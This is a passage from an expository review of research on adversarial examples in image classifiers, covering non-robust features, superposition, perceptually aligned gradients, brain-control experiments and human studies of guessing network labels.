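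Li and colleagues' other result is more damaging to the original account. Ilyas and colleagues had also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they started with an unrelated picture and adjusted it until a robust model's activations just before the output matched those for the training image. Only the features that the robust model uses should then predict the label. Standard training on these images produced a fairly robust network, which suggested that the vulnerability came from the data rather than the training method.

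The protection is weak. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the network trained on these images had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 its robust accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues found the same weakness using AutoAttack, and found almost no robustness in networks that learned from these images without labels. They infer that robust features in the data are not enough to make a model robust.

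According to Crawford and colleagues, most successful attacks on the new network at 8/255 changed features that its copies shared, so non-robust features had returned even though the data were meant to exclude them. They argue that a dataset alone can't determine which features a network will learn, because a feature depends partly on how the network processes the images.

### Medical images and unaltered photographs

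Most of this evidence comes from small pictures of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, with a budget of 4/255 (*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, April 2026). A specialist would see no relation between the images and their labels. Models trained on these images still beat chance on all five sets. Balanced accuracy (the average over classes) was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The targets were random, so Goh's objection applies, and some of this accuracy may come from faint traces of visible content.

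The study also measured how much these features help a model that can use all features. On the tissue slides, an ordinarily trained model reached 88.55%, while an adversarially trained model, which relies mainly on robust features, reached 76.08%. When Mouton and colleagues altered the test images with blurring, compression, contrast shifts and similar changes, the order reversed, with the ordinary model at 24.89% and the robust one at 45.78%. A hospital that tested both models only on clean slides would choose the one that performs worse when scanner settings change. However, the images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the changes were artificial, so the size of the effect in a real clinic is unknown.

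Non-robust features may also cause errors on unaltered photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The standard model alone was right on 5,002 of them, as one would expect if non-robust features generally help. But on 2,140 (4.3%), only the adversarially trained model was right. Zhang and colleagues propose that fine detail in these photographs misleads the standard model, and they call the misleading patterns natural jammers.

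When they filtered out the finest detail, the standard model's label became correct for 31.8% of the 2,140 photographs. They also transplanted the fine detail from these photographs onto others that both models had classified correctly. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail misleads the model only in combination with the rest of the photograph it came from.

The filtering result is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues selected these photographs because the standard model got them wrong, so its accuracy on them started at zero and any change to the images could only raise it. Some of the errors were probably so marginal that a slight change in any direction would reverse them. Cropping 2% from the edges supports this reading, since 738 photographs left the group and 873 others joined it, while its total size barely changed. The group also differed greatly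 between architectures. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a stable failure rate, with small changes altering which pictures fail. Ordinary disagreement between two imperfect models would produce roughly the same pattern, so the study makes it plausible that natural photographs contain harmful non-robust features but does not show how common they are.

### Features that share neurons

A rival account explains adversarial perturbations by how a model stores its features rather than by which features it learns. A layer often has to represent more features than it has neurons. It does this through superposition, which means storing the extra features as overlapping patterns of activation that interfere with one another. The interference is usually small because any one photograph contains only a few of the features, but an attacker can make it large.

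The smallest case has two features and one neuron. Let $a_1$ be the strength of whiskers in a picture and $a_2$ the strength of wheels, each between 0 and 1. Whiskers raise the neuron's activation and wheels lower it:

$$h = a_1 - a_2$$

Later layers treat a value of $h$ above 0.5 as whiskers and a value below −0.5 as wheels. A cat gives $h = 1$ and a car gives $h = -1$. Hardly any photographs contain both, so one neuron can represent both whiskers and wheels.

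Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3. In the cat picture, whiskers fall to 0.7 and wheels rise to 0.3, so $h = 0.4$, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the network no longer detects whiskers. If each feature had its own neuron with the same threshold, the values would be 0.7 and 0.3, and the network would still correctly detect whiskers and no wheels.

The general formula appears in Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which first appeared in October 2025 under another title. If each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in the space of activations, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

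$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \left(v_j^\top v_i\right)$$

The sum is the interference. The example has one other feature, and the overlap $v_1^\top v_2$ is −1. Real overlaps are smaller, but there are many more of them. If 100 features each overlap with whiskers by 0.1 and the attacker changes each by 0.05 in the harmful direction, the reading shifts by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. That is ten times what the attacker could achieve by changing the whiskers alone. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same kind of addition for pixels. Interference would also explain why perturbations look like static, since small changes to 100 unrelated features don't combine into anything recognisable.

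Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea first in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. The networks represented more features when each feature was rarer in the data, and those that represented more features were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training also reduced the number of features per neuron, so the effect ran in both directions.

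No one has a list of the features in a real network, so for ResNet18 on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large set of candidate features and is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. It rebuilt the activations of robust models more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, attacked images also activated 2.8 times as many of these features as unaltered images did.

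Non-robust features seem to offer another explanation for the better reconstruction, though Gorton and Lewis say they can think of none. A model that has learned to ignore thousands of faint patterns has fewer features to encode, so its activations should be easier to reconstruct whether or not superposition caused its earlier vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not vary superposition directly in a real network, so their evidence that it causes vulnerability comes from toy models. They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, arguing that the perturbations teach a new model something about real photographs because they combine useful features that interfere with each other.

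Stevinson and colleagues have firmer evidence of cause, again from small networks. They built a classification task in which they could calculate the correct class of any altered input. The attacks they predicted from the overlaps between class directions matched the actual attacks with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many neurons as classes, it represented the classes separately, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs.

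Their results for image classifiers are more mixed. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the overlaps and the pattern of an attack was 0.89 when the layer before the output had two neurons, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-neuron networks were also poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-neuron networks. The effect can also occur without a narrow layer. Increasing weight decay, a common setting that keeps a network's weights small and makes its activations vary along fewer directions, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 in networks with no such layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it explains the vulnerability of every network.

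If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, published in December of that year, found that it does not. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the activity is spread among them. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity and the layer has $N$ neurons, then

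$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. In a layer of two neurons, $\psi$ is then 2, and any $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition. If one of the four features accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2.

With only two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, up to double in some networks. With ten classes, it tended to reduce the number, by up to 60%. The number tended to rise in larger networks and fall in smaller ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one short of capacity has to drop some.

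This may explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only a reduction, since their ResNet18 had to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes and probably had little spare capacity. However, the two studies used different measures, and both measures depend on how well a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features. The December result rules out a simple rule that robustness always comes from less superposition. The arrangement of the overlaps could still matter more than their number. Gorton and Lewis had already suspected this because some of their robust toy models were more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

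### What each account implies about a model's structure

If an attack exploits a bug, the model may represent pictures much as people do, apart from accidental gaps that differ between training runs. Combining separately trained copies of the network or smoothing its training should then close many of the gaps without changing what the model has learned.

On this view, the model uses non-robust features as evidence that people lack, and other models trained on the same labels use similar evidence. Its activations change under attack because patterns it relies on have changed, even though the content that people see has not. Under a strict definition of robustness, activations should change only when content does. The representation fails this test if content means what people see, but it might pass if content means whatever predicts the label. Making the representation robust means stopping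 the model from using some of this evidence, which usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images.

With superposition, a model can have exactly the features that people use and still be fragile because of how those features overlap. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it shares with other features. Robustness would then depend on how the features are arranged, and a network with more dimensions might become robust without giving up any feature.

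In principle, researchers could test these last two accounts against each other by giving a network enough neurons to keep all its features apart. Attacks should then fail if overlap was the cause, but succeed if the network still relies on faint patterns. Gorton and Lewis note that nobody has a method for setting the amount of superposition in a real network, so for now the experiment works only in toy models, whose designers choose the features. The two causes may also reinforce each other, because a network that learns thousands of faint patterns must fit more features into the same number of neurons.

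## The view that readable attacks reveal a robust representation

If attacks on ordinary models look like static because those models use patterns people can't see, then attacks on a model trained to ignore such patterns should have to alter something visible. Attacks on adversarially trained models often do, and people who look at the altered image may name the same class as the model. Some researchers infer that these models' internal representations encode what people see.

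### What attacks on robust models look like

In an early example, Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust digit classifier and produced an altered 9 that people can also read as a 4 or a 7. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues described the effect more generally in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They plotted the gradient of the loss as a picture showing how strongly the loss depends on each pixel. The plots for robust models matched what people notice in an image much better than those for standard models. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to make pictures by repeatedly changing an image's pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. The results looked like that class, whereas the same procedure on a standard network produces a grainy version of the original. Engstrom and colleagues reported similar results that year. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton named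 the property "perceptually aligned gradients" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019). A model has this property if changing an image to raise the model's score for a class makes the image look like that class to people.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) did not accept the digits as an example. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, they wrote that even for handwritten digits, no neural network yet had adversarial perturbations that were large and made sense to people. They presented their own model, for which most adversarial images moved strongly towards the point where people would hesitate between the original digit and another. Their claim may be compatible with the earlier one, because an attack that is allowed large changes can continue until a new digit appears, even if a much smaller, meaningless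 change would already have altered the label. A readable image is better evidence about the model when the attacker needed the readable change to fool it.

### From a readable change to what the model uses

The inference from the picture to the model depends on how an attacker spends a limited budget. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the score of the assigned class $t$ changes roughly in proportion to its gradient:

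$$z_t(x+\delta) \approx z_t(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x z_t(x)$$

Under an $\ell_2$ budget of ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x z_t(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_t(x)\|_2}$$

The attacker changes each pixel in proportion to its effect on the score, so the perturbation shows what the score is most sensitive to. If people can recognise something in the perturbation, the model must be sensitive to something people see.

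The most accurate version of the invented dog-and-cat program weights the faint texture 40 times as heavily as the outline. An attacker limited to an $\ell_2$ change of 0.2 therefore alters mostly the texture and moves the outline by only 0.005, so the answer changes but people see no difference. A version that uses only the outline gives an average dog a score of 1, so the attacker has to move the outline by more than 1 to change the answer. That makes the outline closer to a typical cat's than a typical dog's, and people would probably say "cat" too.

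Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training has this effect on a simple kind of data. One strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many faint features are each barely related to the class. If there are 10,000 faint features, each shifted by 0.04 towards the correct class, with noise of standard deviation 1, their average is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who moves each one by 0.08 towards the wrong class makes the average wrong just as often. Any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered data can be right at most 19% of the time under this attack. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature, so an attacker has to change that feature to fool it. This classifier is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack on the faint features.

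The proof does not involve human vision, and people might not notice the strong feature either. The connection to human vision comes from the budget, which is meant to allow only changes that people ignore. Tsipras and colleagues argue that training a model to ignore the same changes gives it some of the invariances of human vision, so its representation should be closer to ours. This is plausible, but training enforces these invariances only in the model's output, so the activations can still change when the label does not.

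A perturbation also shows only the most efficient way to change a score near one image. The first version of the program still uses the outline, though the attack hardly changes it. So a model may still have the features people use when an attack on it is unreadable, and a readable attack doesn't reveal everything the model uses.

### Classifiers that are robust by averaging

Perceptually aligned gradients might have been a side effect of training on attacked images. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust in a different way. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times, runs an ordinary network $f$ on each noisy copy, and averages the scores:

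$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+u)\right]$$

Two similar images produce largely the same range of noisy copies, so the model's average outputs over those copies can't differ much. This makes it possible to prove that the label stays the same within some $\ell_2$ distance of the image. Adversarial training of large networks does not provide such a guarantee.

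The base network in the main experiments was a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with random noise but never on adversarial images. Kaur and colleagues set the noise level σ to 0.5 and attacked the smoothed version with an $\ell_2$ budget of 40, on pixel values between 0 and 1. The altered images took on coherent traits of the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network but not for a standard one. With a σ of 1, the attack tended to produce a single object, while with a σ of 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the picture.

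This makes it unlikely that only adversarial training produces the effect. But the evidence consists of pictures for readers to judge, with no test on viewers, and some are odd. One image of a solar dish, made using the smoothed network, contains several overlapping dishes. The network seems to respond to the right parts even when they don't form a single object.

### Robustness off the image manifold

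Most arrays of pixel values look like static. Realistic photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and researchers often picture this part as a thin curved surface, called the image manifold. Some small changes to a photograph, such as making a dog's ear slightly longer, keep it on the surface, but most changes, including random speckle, move it off.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this picture to explain the readable gradients. Let $f$ be a model's score for one class, $u$ a small random change to the image, and $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of that change that points off the manifold. The model is off-manifold robust, to a degree ρ, if

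$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\right)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x+u)-f(x)\right)^2\right]} \le \rho$$

A small ρ means almost all of the score's response to noise comes from the part of the noise that keeps the image realistic.

They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to a property of the gradient. Write $g$ for the gradient and $g_{\text{off}}$ for its off-manifold part. A small change $u$ moves the score by about $g^\top u$, and for normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ the average square of this is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. The same step turns the numerator into $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$, so the ratio becomes

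$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

If ρ is 0.04, the off-manifold part is at most a fifth as long as the whole gradient. An attacker who follows such a gradient moves from one realistic picture towards another, so people can recognise the result.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction equally, yet Srinivas and colleagues argue that it removes off-manifold sensitivity first. A classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell a dog from a cat, but it can lose sensitivity off the manifold without becoming less accurate on real photographs. They found this pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods. As they increased the weight on robustness, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. With further increases, on-manifold sensitivity fell as well, and accuracy dropped steeply.

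Readability peaked in between. The gradients of very robust, inaccurate models were less readable than those of moderately robust ones, so more robustness does not always bring a model closer to human vision. (Whether readable gradients make a model resist attack is a separate question.)

The manifold includes realistic changes that have nothing to do with the class, such as a different background, so staying on it isn't quite enough. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one with perfect knowledge of how the data arise, highlight only the parts of the image that indicate the class. They suppose that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they have this property. In a test, they added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference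 was much larger for a robust network.

The explanation fits the evidence well, but parts of it are still conjecture. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. They also used a computed measure to judge how meaningful the gradients looked, rather than asking people. They compared each gradient with one from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and scored the resemblance with a measure based on AlexNet's activations that is known to track human judgements of similarity.

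Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) had earlier raised a more basic doubt in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They also found that attacks on robust models stay closer to the image manifold, but warned that a gradient can look meaningful to people without describing the model's internal representation. Two popular methods for visualising a network's decisions produce sharp pictures mainly because they partly reconstruct the input image, whatever the network decides. Kim and colleagues therefore tested the gradients without human judges. They used the gradients to rank the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by importance, blanked out either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels, trained a new network on what was left and measured how far its accuracy fell. In nearly every setting, the rankings were better when the original network had trained against stronger attacks.

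They take this as proof that adversarial training makes the gradient a better description of the internal representation. The test is only indirect evidence for this, because it measures the accuracy of a new network. It shows that the highlighted pixels carry information about the class, but the original network may not have used that information in the same way.

### Changing what people see

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) measured whether perturbations change people's answers, which none of the experiments described so far did. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each photograph, altered or not, for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

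The study used four versions of ResNet-50 to guide the alterations, one standard and three adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The attacks had budgets of up to 50, though the study concentrated on those up to 30. For comparison, two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. A budget of 30 spread evenly over the image would change each colour value by about 20 of the 255 steps, which is visible. That budget is also ten times the one used to train the model that worked best.

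The size of the perturbations alone does not explain the results, because people can still recognise images with random noise of up to about 30. Perturbations from the standard model also hardly affected their answers. When perturbations came from the model trained at a budget of 3 and the attack budget was 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original class. The model trained at 1 matched people less well, and the one trained at 10 needed larger perturbations for the same effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing alone does not explain the errors.

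An attack can change people's answers simply by making the animal hard to recognise, so the targeted version of the experiment is more informative. In this version, the attack aimed at one of the eight other categories, chosen in advance. At a budget of 30, perturbations from the robust model led people to pick the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations from the standard model had no such effect. Blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same budget didn't either, so the robust model's perturbations were a much more efficient way to suggest that category.

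The method also worked on other starting images, with rates of 51% for pictures of the same nine categories from another source, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and 70% for pure noise. The 70% figure calls for caution because Gaziv and colleagues note that the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories. Someone who has to choose one of nine animals will pick the closest, even if the picture doesn't look much like any of them.

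They also compared people with a second model of the same kind, trained from different random starting weights. This is fairer than a comparison with the attacked model, because nobody can compute an attack directly against a human brain. The perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as it changed the second model's. So there is a range of perturbation sizes at which a robust model has changed its answer and most people have not. Within that range the attack is still adversarial in the ordinary sense. People tend to agree with the model only when the perturbation is larger.

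### Changing responses in the visual cortex

People's answers reflect only the end result of visual processing. To compare intermediate stages, several teams have used models to design images that should change the activity of particular brain areas, mostly in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from electrodes in three macaques. On the first day, the monkeys viewed thousands of photographs, and overnight the team fitted the activations of a robust ResNet-50 to the responses at about ten recording sites. They then used the model to alter new photographs to raise activity at one site without changing activity at the others. In one experiment, a site that had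 fired between 54 and 294 times a second for unaltered photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones. Changes at the other sites were typically close to zero. When the team aimed at combinations of sites, the intended change averaged about 2.6 times the unintended one, which was less precise than the model had predicted.

These perturbations were nearly invisible, so the experiment is not evidence about readable attacks. If anything, it complicates the strict definition of a robust representation, under which activations change only when the image's content changes. Activity at sites in the monkeys' visual cortex went beyond its natural range while the picture looked almost the same to people. The team suggests that many patterns of cortical activity may correspond to the same perception. If so, we can't expect a model with human-like vision to have perfectly stable activations either.

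McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, studied human brain areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. They fitted 14 existing networks and a set of robust ResNet-50s to published fMRI data from four people. The fitted models predicted responses about equally well, but imperceptible perturbations greatly changed the standard models' predictions. McNeal and Ratan Murty then enlarged the perturbations until each model's prediction had changed by the same amount. The images hardly changed for standard models, but for robust models they changed in ways that matched what the brain area responds to. For the face area, the picture became more or less face-like, and for the scene area, increasing the predicted response turned people into background.

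Part of that contrast follows from the method. Much smaller perturbations had the same effect on the standard models, and a very small perturbation can't produce a visible face. More importantly, nobody has viewed the altered images in a scanner, so the study shows only what the fitted models predict. McNeal and Ratan Murty present these predictions as a hypothesis for future experiments.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested the predictions of both a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Using 800 photographs, they fitted each model to the responses of sites in face-selective areas of a macaque's brain. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from an image that should suppress a site's activity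 to one that should strongly increase it, and the monkey viewed the altered images the next day. The table gives the average correlation between intended and actual activity at five sites per animal.

| | Robust model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The robust model's images seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, while the standard model's images seemed to emphasise local textures such as hair and fur. The team also made images for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual responses.

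The same pattern has appeared in larger samples. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from five macaques with ten models, in which adversarially trained networks of two architectures controlled neurons most consistently. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince's team for the same conclusion.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how two models can predict equally well and yet differ so much in control. Suppose a neuron responds only to shape, with a weight of 1, and that in natural photographs shape has a standard deviation of 1 and fine detail only 0.01. If a fitted model wrongly gives detail a weight of 5, its predictions for those photographs will typically be off by only 0.05, which is hard to notice in the data. But when the model is used to design an image, the changes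 are made in proportion to the model's weights, so each unit of change puts 0.98 into detail and 0.2 into shape. The model predicts that the neuron's activity will rise by 5.1, but it rises by only 0.2.

This is the off-manifold account applied to a neuron instead of a class score. Wang and colleagues add that some models that can't control neurons with their own images can still predict which of another model's images will control them. Such models encode the features the neuron responds to, but their own attacks don't show this because those attacks change fine detail instead.

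### Why control is better evidence than a readable picture

A researcher who sees a cat in an altered image usually knows that the attack was aimed at "cat", and may have picked the best example. In the control experiments, the model's target is fixed before anyone sees the image, and knowledge of the target can't influence the responses of the viewers or neurons. A standard model with the same architecture serves as a comparison.

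Control also separates features that normally occur together. Contours and fur both indicate a monkey's face, so a model that uses fur can predict a contour-sensitive neuron's responses to ordinary photographs. If an experimenter changes only the fur, the model no longer predicts the neuron's responses. When a robust model's perturbations move people's answers to a category chosen in advance 60% of the time, the model must be sensitive to something that affects human recognition, because neither chance nor a flattering visualisation would produce that rate.

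Reznik and colleagues point out that attacks could transfer from a model to people even if their representations only partly matched. Suppose a program told dogs from cats only by their ears. An attack on it would redraw the ears, and some people would change their answer because they use ears too. The attack would transfer even though the program would also call other objects with pointed ears cats. Reznik and colleagues also found in their own tests that robust models and people still disagree about categories.

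These experiments also start with changes that affect the model and test whether they affect people, so they don't look for changes that affect people but not the model. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) slightly altered handwritten digits so that people read them as different digits. The models that best resisted ordinary attacks tended to agree with people's new answers less often than other models did, because adversarial training had taught them to ignore small changes, including some that matter to people.

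## The view that people partly see what the machine sees

Some researchers think that standard models already share something with human vision. Perturbations from a standard model had almost no effect in the experiment that used robust models to change people's answers, but these researchers think more sensitive tests reveal the similarity. In such tests, people can often guess from a short list which class a model assigned to an adversarial image, and a perturbation can shift their choices towards that class. The model may therefore be responding to something that people also respond to, which would make its wrong answers less strange than they look.

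The main studies attacked networks that are now old, such as LeNet, AlexNet and Inception V3, though the latest, from 2023, included a few vision transformers. Because vision models have changed a great deal since then and human eyes have not, the studies are best read as tests of human vision, and their agreement rates apply only to the networks they used.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments on five sets of images that other researchers had made to fool networks. About 200 people took part online in each of the first seven experiments, and 400 in the last. In most of the experiments, participants learned that a machine had named the pictures, sometimes with surprising answers, and had to guess the names it had given.

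Four of the experiments used abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had refined until AlexNet identified them as familiar objects. AlexNet labelled a round golden blob a "bagel" and crossed red lines that resemble stitching a "baseball". These images have no original class, so the only class people can recognise in them is the one AlexNet assigned. The other image sets contained coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading texture.

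Participants usually chose between the machine's label and one or more other labels, called foils. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on an average image. The table gives both figures.

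| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement per image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns (AlexNet) | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same patterns | All 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same patterns | All 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
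| 8 static images | Which image fits a given label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 digits (LeNet) | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a patch (Inception V3) | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 rendered objects (Inception V3) | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

### Why 90% of participants can mean 10% agreement

With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses at random will match the machine's label once on average. A participant who matched it twice therefore counted as above chance, just like one who matched it 48 times. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants who matched it exactly once as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would pass this test by guessing at random. Nearly 90% of the real participants passed, but none of the 335 people in the two 48-label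 experiments chose the machine's label for even half of the images.

Even a weak tendency to agree with the machine can put a large share of people above chance. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, about nine in ten runs of 48 tosses will contain more heads than tails. The results were similar when people had to pick between the machine's first and second choices. They agreed with the machine on 62% of images, and 91% of people agreed more often than chance. A reviewer of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues compared the share of people above chance to the number of dieters who lost any weight, and the rate of agreement to how much weight they lost. Counting the dieters who lost weight can refute a claim that the diet never works, but it can't show that the diet works well.

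A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, used a stricter count that included only participants whose own results were statistically distinguishable from guessing. This lowered the share from 98% to 81.2% in the first experiment, from 91% to 31.3% in the second and from 89% to 15.1% for the digits. The figures are lower partly because the test is harder, since at most a few per cent of people would pass it by blind guessing. In the experiment with eight static images, participants had to match at least five to pass. The post also found that people answered "8" to most of the digit images, whichever digit the network had reported, a problem that no choice of test can remove.

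Forced choices also give credit for lucky guesses. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to its list of classes for this reason. Without one, researchers can try to correct for guessing by assuming that people recognise the machine's label in a share $r$ of images and guess blindly among $k$ options in the rest:

$$P = r + \frac{1-r}{k}$$

For the 48 patterns with two options, $P$ is 74.2% and $r$ is 48%. For the same patterns with 48 options, $P$ is 10.1% and $r$ is 8%. If people recognised the objects, $r$ should be about the same in both cases. Fatigue may explain some of the gap, since few people will read 48 labels for every picture. But the formula's assumption is probably wrong too, because people can see that "bagel" fits a golden blob better than "pinwheel" without recognising a bagel in it.

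### How the foils change the answer

Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the alternative labels people could choose. They showed ten of the 48 patterns, each with four labels. One group of 100 people saw the machine's label with three random alternatives. Another 100 saw it with three alternatives that shared some superficial feature with the image. For example, AlexNet had called a fluorescent orange curve a "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when they shared a feature with the image. Chance was 25% in both cases. The network had been over 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 ImageNet classes available.

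A simple model shows how the same impression of an image can produce both results. Suppose each label has a score for how well it fits the picture, and people choose labels in proportion to their scores. If the machine's label scores $s$ and the foils score $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, then

$$P(\text{machine's label}) = \frac{s}{s + \sum_i f_i}$$

Suppose people choose each label in proportion to its score, and the machine's label scores 3, a random foil 1 and a competing foil 2.5. They would then choose the machine's label 50% of the time (3/6) against three random foils, but 29% of the time (3/10.5) against three competing foils. Against a single random foil they would choose it 75% of the time (3/4), close to the 74% in Zhou and Firestone's first experiment. The scores were picked to fit the data, so the match doesn't prove that people decide this way. But the example shows that an agreement rate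 can't be interpreted without knowing the foils.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated the problem, so their second experiment used the network's own second choice as the foil. For the golden blob, this was "pretzel". People still preferred the first choice, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people could detect features deeper than colour or curvature. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network is over 99% confident, its second choice isn't necessarily the label that people would find hardest to reject.

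The remaining experiments varied the images. In the second, 100 people first viewed five images that the network assigned to the same class and judged which looked most and least like that class. New participants then saw either the best or the worst images, with random foils. They agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and significantly below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both sets. Picking the extremes guarantees some difference between the sets, but the below-chance result still shows that the network classifies as penguins, for example, some images that people would call almost anything else first.

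The third experiment compared images made to fool ImageNet networks with images made to fool digit classifiers, each in a patterned and a static-like version. People had ten options, so chance agreement was 10%. They agreed with the ImageNet networks about 26% of the time. They agreed with the digit classifiers slightly more often than chance on the patterned images and at chance on the static-like ones.

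In their fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues started with random pixels and changed them with a gradient attack until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident in a class. Participants saw three of these images alongside photographs of a target class and tried to choose the image that contained that class. They performed at chance for both networks, and no single image was identified significantly more often than chance.

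People's disagreement with one network might mean little, because networks also disagree with each other about many adversarial images. The fifth experiment therefore used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks had put in the same class. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the foils were random, but slightly below chance when the foils were competitive. They agreed more with each other than with the networks, so they saw something in common that the networks' labels didn't describe.

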